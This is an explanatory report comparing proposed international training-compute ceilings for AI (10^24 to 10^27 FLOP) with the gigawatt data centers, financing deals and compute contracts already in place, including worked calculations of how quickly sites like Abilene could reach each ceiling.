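# Training-compute ceilings above the frontier and the gigawatt AI data centers already financed

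## Training ceilings, headroom and gigawatt data centers

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train one AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who fear that AI systems could escape human control have drafted several international agreements based on such a ceiling. Some set it below the largest training runs that companies had already finished, which would make those companies stop work they do routinely. Others set it above those runs, so no company would have to stop immediately. A ceiling's headroom is its ratio to the largest run so far.

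Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his long 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. This left headroom, since he noted in a footnote that no AI system had yet taken that much compute to train. The data-center campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, belongs to a new class of sites that draw about a gigawatt (a billion watts). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could verify and enforce agreements on such limits, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A gigawatt can therefore power roughly a million H100-equivalents, and more if the chips are newer and do more work per watt. Large training runs often achieve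 30 to 40 percent of their chips' peak speed. At 35 percent, a million H100-equivalents perform 3.5 × 10^20 useful operations a second and reach 10^27 in 33 days.

So a single gigawatt data center could reach a ceiling set above every past training run within five weeks, and investors have already financed data centers of that size. Whether the ceiling costs them money depends on how they plan to use the chips.

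### What a ceiling counts

It is easy to confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, and some authors make matters worse by writing the speed as FLOPS. FLOP measures a quantity of work. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip, or a cluster of connected chips, does that work. For a run on identical chips a simple product links the quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization here is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. A small cluster can do as much computation as a large one if its owner is willing to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, calculated an extreme case in which 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This implies about 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, which an H100 can deliver in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. In 16-bit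 arithmetic at 35 percent utilization, the same chips would need more than five and a half years.

Number format matters for the law as well as for the engineering. In *Close the gates* (2023), an earlier version of his argument, Aguirre cautioned that hardware performance can vary by a factor of ten with the precision of the arithmetic and the architecture of the chip. Miotti is the only drafter to specify a precision, defining a FLOP as a 32-bit operation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Developers train large models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading most of their arithmetic would not count. He presumably did not intend that, but a treaty needs a rule for converting between formats. With ceilings spaced at powers of ten, a careless rule could move a limit most of the way to the next level.

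AI chips are used for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, which is the main reason a rule about training cannot simply limit the size of data centers. A gigawatt site that serves customers all year may never train a frontier model, while a much smaller site could train a large model slowly.

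*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal study, starts from the observation that performance rises with training compute, with occasional leaps. MIRI adds a practical reason to measure training compute: a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it begins, whereas nobody can know a model's capabilities until it exists, when a ban may come too late. Training compute is still only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If that holds, headroom in FLOP understates headroom in capability, because after two years a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would admit models that would have taken 9 × 10^27 FLOP to train when the ceiling was set.

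The total also has to include all the computation used to train a model, and the drafts differ on this more than a comparison of their round numbers would show. A developer could evade a limit on each chip, or on each job that a cluster runs, by splitting one large run into many small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this task splitting and discusses a remedy from the hardware literature, in which secure processors attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result so that an inspector can add up all the operations behind the final model.

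Aguirre goes further back. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines a model's training compute as everything in its computational history, including data preparation, the main training, later fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model whose output served as training data. Trial models that a human judged and discarded do not count. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one model, uses it to write training data, and spends 6 × 10^26 on a successor. Each run alone would respect a ceiling of 10^27, but under Aguirre's definition the successor totals 1.1 × 10^27 and is illegal. The chapter itself states the limit more broadly, as a cap on the total compute behind any model *output*, which also counts inference. A ceiling of 10^27 in Aguirre's sense is therefore tighter than the same figure applied to single runs, by an amount that depends on how heavily developers train new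 models on the outputs of old ones.

### The proposed levels

A training-compute ceiling forbids runs above a set amount of compute, but many numbers in this field are thresholds that trigger requirements instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two that governments have written into rules. The European Union's AI Act applies its systemic-risk provisions to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models". A developer may cross either threshold if it meets the requirements. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also sets a threshold that triggers oversight, and the campaign group ControlAI recommends that US lawmakers require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP.

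Two proposals have set the lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty prohibited developing, deploying, possessing or using any system above that level, and regulated systems from 10^21 FLOP upward. Aguirre estimated the same year that a model such as GPT-4, then the leading system, took about 10^25 FLOP to train. By that estimate, GPT-4 was about ten times over Miotti's limit, so the treaty would have outlawed a product already on the market.

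MIRI's researchers returned to the figure two years later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, people could keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, and could train them further up to a separate limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10^23. MIRI says it set the ceiling far below the frontier as a precaution, because it is uncertain where danger begins. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both models, which MIRI classes as near-frontier,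 would have been over the ceiling.

It is less clear whether 10^25 is meant as a ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who set out to design a "Compute Pause Button", say that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 as "an initial ceiling", but in the same sentence they describe crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which is a different rule. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a strict limit, and their classification deserves some weight because Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. Either way, 10^25 was well below the largest training runs of 2025.

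Only the 10^27 ceiling left developers room for larger runs. Aguirre proposes it as a starting value that an international agency could later lower or raise. In his example scenario, the US government first asks companies not to start new runs that might exceed the limit, then requires them to register runs above 10^25 while it negotiates with China and others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and co-authors to hold off the risk of extinction for at least 20 years, sets the same ceiling, with licensing from 10^25. Miotti's proposed ceiling had thus risen a thousandfold since 2023. The largest runs had grown far less, so his ceiling went from a tenth of the frontier to above it.

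| Proposal | Ceiling for one model | Lower tier | Rule on speed or cluster size | Position when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | regulation from 10^21 | none in FLOP/s | below the frontier |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | monitoring from 10^22 | no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | below |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP (ban or trigger) | none given | 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, as a trigger | below |
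| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | registration from 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | above |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed in 2026 | 10^27 FLOP | licence from 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s, object unstated | above |

### The separate limits on speed

Two of these proposals also set a hard limit in FLOP/s, which could matter more to the owner of a gigawatt site than the ceiling on training. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference and does not restrict a cluster's speed during training. He defines the rate as the compute that goes into an AI system's next output divided by the time between outputs, and he aims to keep a very capable system from thinking too fast. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the same number for the capacity of a cluster, which is a different limit.

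At peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of a gigawatt site, produce 10^20 FLOP/s. It is unclear whether a site that devotes all its chips to serving one popular model would break Aguirre's rule. A rule of thumb in his appendix suggests it would, because it treats a model's rate as roughly the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. The formal definition suggests it would not, because a million unrelated conversations are a million separate series of outputs, each of them slow. The purpose of the limit favors this narrower reading. An owner who depends on income from inference would want the treaty to settle the point in advance.

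The 10^19 FLOP/s limit that Koopmanschap and Barten record for *A Narrow Path* is harder to interpret, because their table does not specify whether it applies to a chip cluster, a data center or a running model. They give 10^17 FLOP/s as the plan's licensing level, and ControlAI, which Miotti leads, sets a licence requirement for cloud providers and data centers at exactly that speed. If the 10^19 limit is of the same kind, no facility could hold more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A gigawatt campus would then be a hundred times the legal size, whatever its owner ran on it. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling would also have little effect, because a cluster of the permitted speed would need nine years to reach it at 35 percent utilization. This reading is an inference from related documents, but it does show that a proposal whose FLOP ceiling looks generous can still be prohibitive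 because of its FLOP/s limit.

The rule in MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has another purpose, which is to keep large clusters under inspection. It allows concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### The largest known run

How much headroom a ceiling leaves depends on the compute used in the largest training run so far, which outsiders know only roughly. The largest published estimate for a single model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, from the research institute Epoch AI, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice that estimate, while 10^25 is a fiftieth of it and 10^24 a five-hundredth.

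No comparable public estimate is known for the closed models of 2026. Even in late 2025, Scher and colleagues could find confident compute estimates for only some of the notable models they plotted. Growth since then has to be extrapolated. Al Ramiah and colleagues, drawing on Epoch AI, report that the compute behind top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. One more year at that pace after Grok 4 would put the largest run above 2 × 10^27, which would exceed Aguirre's ceiling.

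That is not evidence that such a run took place. A fourteen-year average can hide a recent slowdown, and a developer with more chips may use them to serve users or run many medium-sized experiments. But the twofold figure is best treated as an upper bound on present headroom, because although estimates of past runs can err in either direction, a larger run that nobody outside the company has measured can only reduce the margin. A government that adopted a ceiling of 10^27 today, believing that no existing model exceeded it, might learn from companies' first declarations that it had banned a model already in use.

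### Three meanings of "above the frontier"

If a training-compute ceiling takes effect while data centers are half-built, there are at least three frontiers to compare it with, and the same ceiling can be above one and below another. Advocates of a high ceiling tend to speak as if there were only one.

Training-compute ceilings are usually compared with past runs. A ceiling passes this test if it exceeds the largest completed run, and headroom measures by how much. Passing means that no existing model exceeds the ceiling, but it doesn't show whether a model trained next year will.

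A ceiling is binding if any developer plans a training run that would exceed it. Comparing the ceiling with planned runs therefore shows whether a company has an immediate reason to fight the rule, but this is the hardest test to apply from outside, because developers seldom announce the size of a run in advance. Headroom alone doesn't determine whether a ceiling is binding, since one with tenfold headroom can block a planned run twenty times the size of the last one, while one with twofold headroom can have no effect if every developer has turned to inference.

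A ceiling can also be compared with financed hardware, meaning the most training compute that the largest cluster already built or paid for could deliver if its owner devoted it to one model. This maximum is normally larger than any planned training run, because owners also want their chips for customers and experiments. A ceiling above the plans but below this maximum stops nobody today, but investors may resist it because it removes an option they may have counted on when they put up the money. Only a ceiling above the maximum leaves everything now financed unaffected, and it restrains nothing until somebody builds more.

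Aguirre's proposed training-compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP was above all past training runs when he proposed it, and may or may not be now. One million H100-equivalents working together would reach it in 33 days. Whether planned runs would exceed it can't be determined from the figure alone.

The hardware test must also specify a run length, because any cluster will eventually pass any ceiling. A million H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilization would take 331 days to reach 10^28 FLOP, so that cluster could not reach a ceiling at that level in a hundred-day run but could in a year-long one. MIRI considers a 730-day run unprecedentedly long. The result also depends on what counts as one cluster, because a developer able to train a single model across several linked campuses can use more compute than any one campus provides.

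## What is built, what is financed and what is only announced

Comparing a ceiling with the hardware companies have already paid for requires a list of that hardware, and how committed companies are to a data center varies widely. Once a site is operating, its owner has spent nearly all the capital and can recover it only by using, renting out or selling the machines. At a site under construction, the owner has paid for land, foundations and some of the buildings, but most of the chips have yet to arrive. Other capacity exists so far only as signed loans, leases and supply contracts, and how much its backers would save by pulling out depends on the exit clauses. A company can drop a plan it has only announced at almost no cost.

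How much an owner saves by stopping construction of a data center partway depends mainly on the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and related equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. The share is lower at a West Virginia campus that the cloud company Nscale is equipping, where chips account for $47 billion of about $71 billion, a total that includes a power plant (The Energy Mag, *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*). An owner who finished the buildings but never bought the chips would therefore have spent roughly a fifth to a third of the full cost.

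### The main sites

The most detailed public record is a database that Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026 it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, so press reports often give two sizes for the same campus. Abilene, for example, has 824 megawatts of IT power but needs about 1.2 gigawatts in all. The table gives IT power and costs that include the chips.

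| Site | Chip owner | Users | Running, Nov 2026 | Projected at completion | Cost at completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 | $58.0 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, early 2028 | $72.9 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW, Nov 2026 | $31.2 billion |
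| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI (likely) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW, spring 2028 | $85.7 billion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | none | 1,632 MW, early 2028 | $61.8 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | none | 1,750 MW, end of 2028 | $66.3 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | none | 1,400 MW, Nov 2028 | $53.0 billion |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank | OpenAI | none | 857 MW, end of 2028 | $32.5 billion |

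Together these eight sites would have 12.2 gigawatts of IT power and cost about $461 billion. Roughly 3.5 gigawatts, or 29 percent, is running, at a cost of about $132 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The database shows no cost for a building until it runs, so the $132 billion excludes what owners have spent on land, steel and power plants at unfinished sites.

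All eight sites are in the United States. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in early November, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The database covers less than half of the world's AI compute and may be missing large Chinese sites. On current evidence, though, a ceiling on what gigawatt sites can do would mainly affect American owners.

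### Operating sites

Abilene is the best documented of the sites now running. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. That matches the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe, which built the campus, had reported earlier. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* extrapolates a 1 November start for them from the pace of the earlier buildings. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had projected completion in the third quarter.

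Colossus 2 has grown faster. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. Interpolating linearly between that figure and the $58 billion projected for the finished site gives a cost of about $47 billion for the 1,246 megawatts now running. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that New Carlisle has cost $39.3 billion so far. The site draws more power than Abilene but has fewer H100-equivalents, 818,000 against just over a million, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips. Power is only a rough guide to how large a training run a site could host.

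The owners of all three sites can no longer avoid spending the money, but the users can still change. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns every chip at Colossus 2 and rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Fairwater Wisconsin shows why a single label for a whole campus can mislead. According to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026), Microsoft announced in June that the site was "fully operational". But according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, only one of eleven planned buildings is running. It has 369 megawatts and cost $14 billion. A second building of about the same size should follow in February 2027. The other nine account for two thirds of the planned power and about $58 billion of the cost. Contractors were still grading the ground for them in May 2026, after Microsoft had replaced an earlier design. The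 full campus would be the largest data center in the database, but most of that capacity can still be cancelled.

The schedule has slipped too. In its 2025 overview *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to hold about five million H100-equivalents within two years. The current projection is 4.5 million in the second quarter of 2028.

### Sites under construction

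Stargate is a $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI reviewed its seven US sites in April 2026, when only Abilene was operating, and found that they would total more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, including cooling and other overhead. Four of the sites are in the table. The other three are Port Washington in Wisconsin (1.3 gigawatts), Saline Township in Michigan (1.4 gigawatts) and Lordstown in Ohio, which will probably stay below 0.3 gigawatts.

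Several of the dates companies first gave are out of date. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reported in 2025 that the Shackelford campus, which the developer Vantage is building 20 kilometers from Abilene, should be complete in 2026. State filings now give February 2027 for completing construction of the first building alone. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six months to install and test equipment, so it expects that building to operate in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. OpenAI had said that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives the end of 2028 for Milam, and in April no large-scale data-center construction was visible at Lordstown. A stormwater permit suggests the end of 2027 for the New Mexico campus, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*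 adds a year as a precaution.

Developers deliver these campuses one building at a time, so they can stop partway through. Each building at Shackelford adds about 140 megawatts and costs about $5.3 billion. If Oracle and Vantage stopped after the fifth building, in March 2028, they would have spent about $26.5 billion of the projected $53 billion, plus any money already spent on the shells of later buildings.

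Satellite images can show buildings but not chip orders. Epoch AI lists the hardware at Milam as unknown, and it assumes from the expected dates that Shackelford will use Nvidia's coming Rubin generation. It is therefore hard to tell from public evidence which of these sites have chips on order and which have only buildings, even though chips could account for more than half the cost.

The large sites built so far took a median of two to two and a half years to go from cleared land to a gigawatt. If governments began negotiating a ceiling now and finished in 2028, most of the sites in the table would already be running.

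### How owners raise the money

The largest technology companies have paid for most of their data centers with cash from their businesses. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of planned capital spending for 2026 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders. The total is now higher because, over the summer, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The total includes some non-AI spending.

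In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would have to cover the difference from savings or raise it from outside investors.

The simplest way for a company to borrow for a data center is to issue ordinary bonds, which the whole company must repay whatever happens to the data center. A company that wants less debt in its own accounts can set up a separate legal entity (a special-purpose vehicle) that borrows the money, owns the data center and rents it back to the company. If the company doesn't control the vehicle, accounting rules may let it leave the vehicle's debt off its balance sheet. The vehicle's lenders depend on the rent, any guarantees that come with it and the resale value of the data center.

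Some financing covers only the chips. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a loan of roughly $36 billion to a vehicle that would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the planned layers as about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, provides protection to the senior lenders, who hold the A notes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the vehicle now carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Augment describes the protection more narrowly, as support for the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth when the lease ends. A debt guarantee and residual-value support can pay out in different circumstances, so a lender would need to read the contract.

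Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt of this kind at $71 billion. That figure appears to include a second loan of $36 billion that is still preliminary, so about half of the debt is better treated as planned.

Buildings last longer than chips, so their leases are longer. Cape Fear Advisors describe a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-center company TeraWulf, while Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom last five years.

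Several companies have separate roles at the Stargate sites. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to build 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites* put the cost at more than $300 billion over five years. At Shackelford, Vantage builds the campus, which it priced at $25 billion, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Vantage and Oracle would still have the buildings and chips if OpenAI's plans changed.

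### Hyperion, deal by deal

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how such a vehicle divides the cost. MTS's *Follow the risk*, an unsigned breakdown that draws on Meta's press release, gives the figures. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to develop a campus of about 2 gigawatts. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, Meta put in land and work already done worth about $2.5 billion, and bond investors supplied $27.3 billion.

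The venture spends about $27 billion of this on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, or $13.5 million per megawatt. Debt and equity together come to nearly $37 billion, about $10 billion more than the construction budget. The venture has to pay interest for years before it collects any rent, which presumably accounts for much of the gap.

Meta then rents the campus. According to its announcement of the deal, the leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend. Investors would be unlikely to finance a building that lasts decades on four years of rent, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture, up to a cap. Meta can therefore leave early, but the capped payment could still be large. Once the leases begin,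 Meta's rent or its guarantee is the bondholders' main protection, and the venture's investors would bear any loss beyond the cap.

The vehicle doesn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts the cost of a complete 1,632-megawatt data center at $61.8 billion, so more than half of the cost is outside the $27 billion budget, mostly for computing equipment that Meta will own. No part of the data center was running in September. The roofs of the first two buildings were finished by April, and the first phase should begin operating in January 2028. Until the chips are delivered, Meta can still send them to another site or, if its supply contracts allow, cancel the order.

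This also helps to explain why press reports give such different prices for Hyperion. Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta raised its stated investment in Louisiana from $10 billion to $50 billion and described a 5-gigawatt facility. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost above $200 billion, for a campus with more than 7 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence yet of 5 gigawatts at the site. Independent checks are difficult because non-disclosure agreements have sealed relevant documents, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy (2026), a Louisiana consumer group. The first 2 gigawatts or so are financed and under construction, and the rest is best counted as announced.

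### Contracts for computing power

AI developers such as Anthropic own few data centers and mostly commit to capacity through contracts. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. These contracts became unusually visible on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public.

The October version of Anthropic's S-1 left the total for purchase commitments and leases blank. On 2 November, Anthropic put it at $895.4 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the total had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to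 National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

Most of these commitments are hard to cancel. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note, estimates that about $213.8 billion of the November total is in deals that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $680 billion, or 76 percent. Tully had reached a similar share from the October filing, where 70 percent of seven contracts worth $630 billion could not be cancelled. The individual terms matter more than the average, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists them for each deal.

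| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, from 2026 | only on default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
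| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | missed delivery or availability targets, or serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The easiest contract to end is the one with SpaceXAI, whose flagship site is already built. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period would cost it a little over $9 billion out of a possible $120.5 billion. The Broadcom and Google contracts are far harder to leave, although much of the capacity they cover will not exist until 2027 or later. Judging how strongly a company would resist a ceiling therefore requires looking at both how much has been built and how firmly the customer is committed. None of the exits in the table is triggered by a change in the law, although a summary of this kind could omit a standard clause on the subject.

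EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so next year's payments would take all of its revenue if sales stopped growing. Anthropic can afford one such year because it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. Its ability to make the later payments depends on customers who have made no comparable commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time.

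OpenAI's position is less clear. Press reports in September 2026 put its projected spending on compute through 2030 at $856 billion. Because OpenAI has filed for its own share sale only confidentially, outsiders cannot tell how much of that projection is covered by signed contracts.

Adding these totals to the technology companies' capital spending would count some computers more than once. When Amazon buys chips for New Carlisle, the purchase appears in Amazon's capital spending, and Anthropic's payments for using them appear in Anthropic's commitments. The same computers can appear a third time in the debt of a special-purpose vehicle.

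### Plans that changed

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but by April 2026 it had dropped the expansion and decided to direct the capacity to other locations. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe to develop the adjacent 900 megawatts. In West Virginia, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the Nscale campus in March 2026 but abandoned the deal during the summer. Anthropic then took 460 megawatts there on a six-year contract.

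In both cases one company gave up a site and another took it over within months, so the withdrawals changed who would use the power but removed little or no capacity. Leaving cost the first company little because demand for compute was strong in 2026. A ceiling that reduced every developer's demand would also remove the replacement customer.

Other plans have shrunk or met resistance. Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan Stargate site faces local opposition. Texas has paused grid approvals, which is a greater threat to campuses that still need a connection than to those that generate their own electricity. There are no public plans to connect the Shackelford campus to the grid, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, and SoftBank's energy subsidiary intends to build most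 of Milam's power supply itself.

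## How large a training run the new sites could host

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the length of the run. Epoch AI's site database covers the first two, while the other two depend on the developer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30 percent utilization and a run of 100 days, about as long as the runs for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3. Those are reasonable defaults for comparing sites.

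### Abilene, step by step

Each of Abilene's eight buildings holds about 50,400 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total of about 403,000. One Blackwell chip performs up to 5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the campus peaks at 2.02 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing that by an H100's peak of 1.979 × 10^15 in the same format gives the 1.019 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists for the site.

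Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed because, to its authors' knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100 runs half as fast, at about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and so does a Blackwell chip. The count of H100-equivalents at Abilene is therefore the same in either format, but the FLOP they deliver in a given time is not. In 16-bit, the slower case, a 100-day run comes to:

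1.019 × 10^6 H100-equivalents × 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP

A 100-day training run at Abilene would perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times the estimate for Grok 4. At this rate, the site would pass 10^27 FLOP after 38 days and 10^28 after about 380. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would perform 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, reaching 10^27 in 19 days and 10^28 in 191.

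Using speeds from chip data sheets can introduce another twofold error. Chipmakers often quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros placed in a regular pattern, which doubles the advertised figure. Epoch AI halves these figures because, as far as its researchers know, frontier training doesn't use this mode. A regulator who put the advertised speed into the formula would expect Abilene to reach a ceiling in half the time it needs.

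The chip count is also an estimate, though a good one by the standards of this field. Epoch AI found six sources for Abilene's power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building including cooling, and settled on 147. With only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed, Abilene would take 51 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, still well within the length of an ordinary training run.

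### Ten gigawatts on the same basis

Epoch AI's study of decentralized training describes a much larger system, a network of 23 data centers beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States. The data centers would have ten gigawatts in total, including cooling, enough to run about 51,000 racks of 72 Blackwell chips with a combined peak of roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, the network would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. It would reach 10^28 FLOP after 19 days, 10^29 after 193 days, and 10^30 after more than five years.

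In 16-bit, the network would perform 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, ten times Abilene's 2.6 × 10^27. The study's figure is twenty times Abilene's, rather than ten, because its appendix takes each rack's speed from the 8-bit specification. At the 16-bit speed, the network would reach 10^28 FLOP in 39 days, 10^29 in 386 days and 10^30 in more than ten years.

No company has announced this network, which would have about 10 million H100-equivalents. But Abilene, Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion and Milam should together have close to 16 million by the end of 2028, if Epoch AI's projections hold. The chips at each site have a different owner, and some of the owners are competitors, which is a larger obstacle to joining the sites than distance.

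### Sites due in 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI projected in August that Colossus 2 would reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. At 30 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it would then need 107 days to pass 10^28 FLOP, just missing a 100-day deadline. Utilization of 33 percent would be enough to meet it.

The next generation of chips complicates the conversion for the sites due in 2028 because its speed advantage depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will have 4.53 million H100-equivalents in May 2028. The first building has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the nine buildings planned for 2028 would have about 2,400. This increase implies newer chips, presumably Nvidia's Rubin generation. According to Nvidia, a plant with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 × 10^20 in 16-bit. Per chip,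 Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 8-bit and 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

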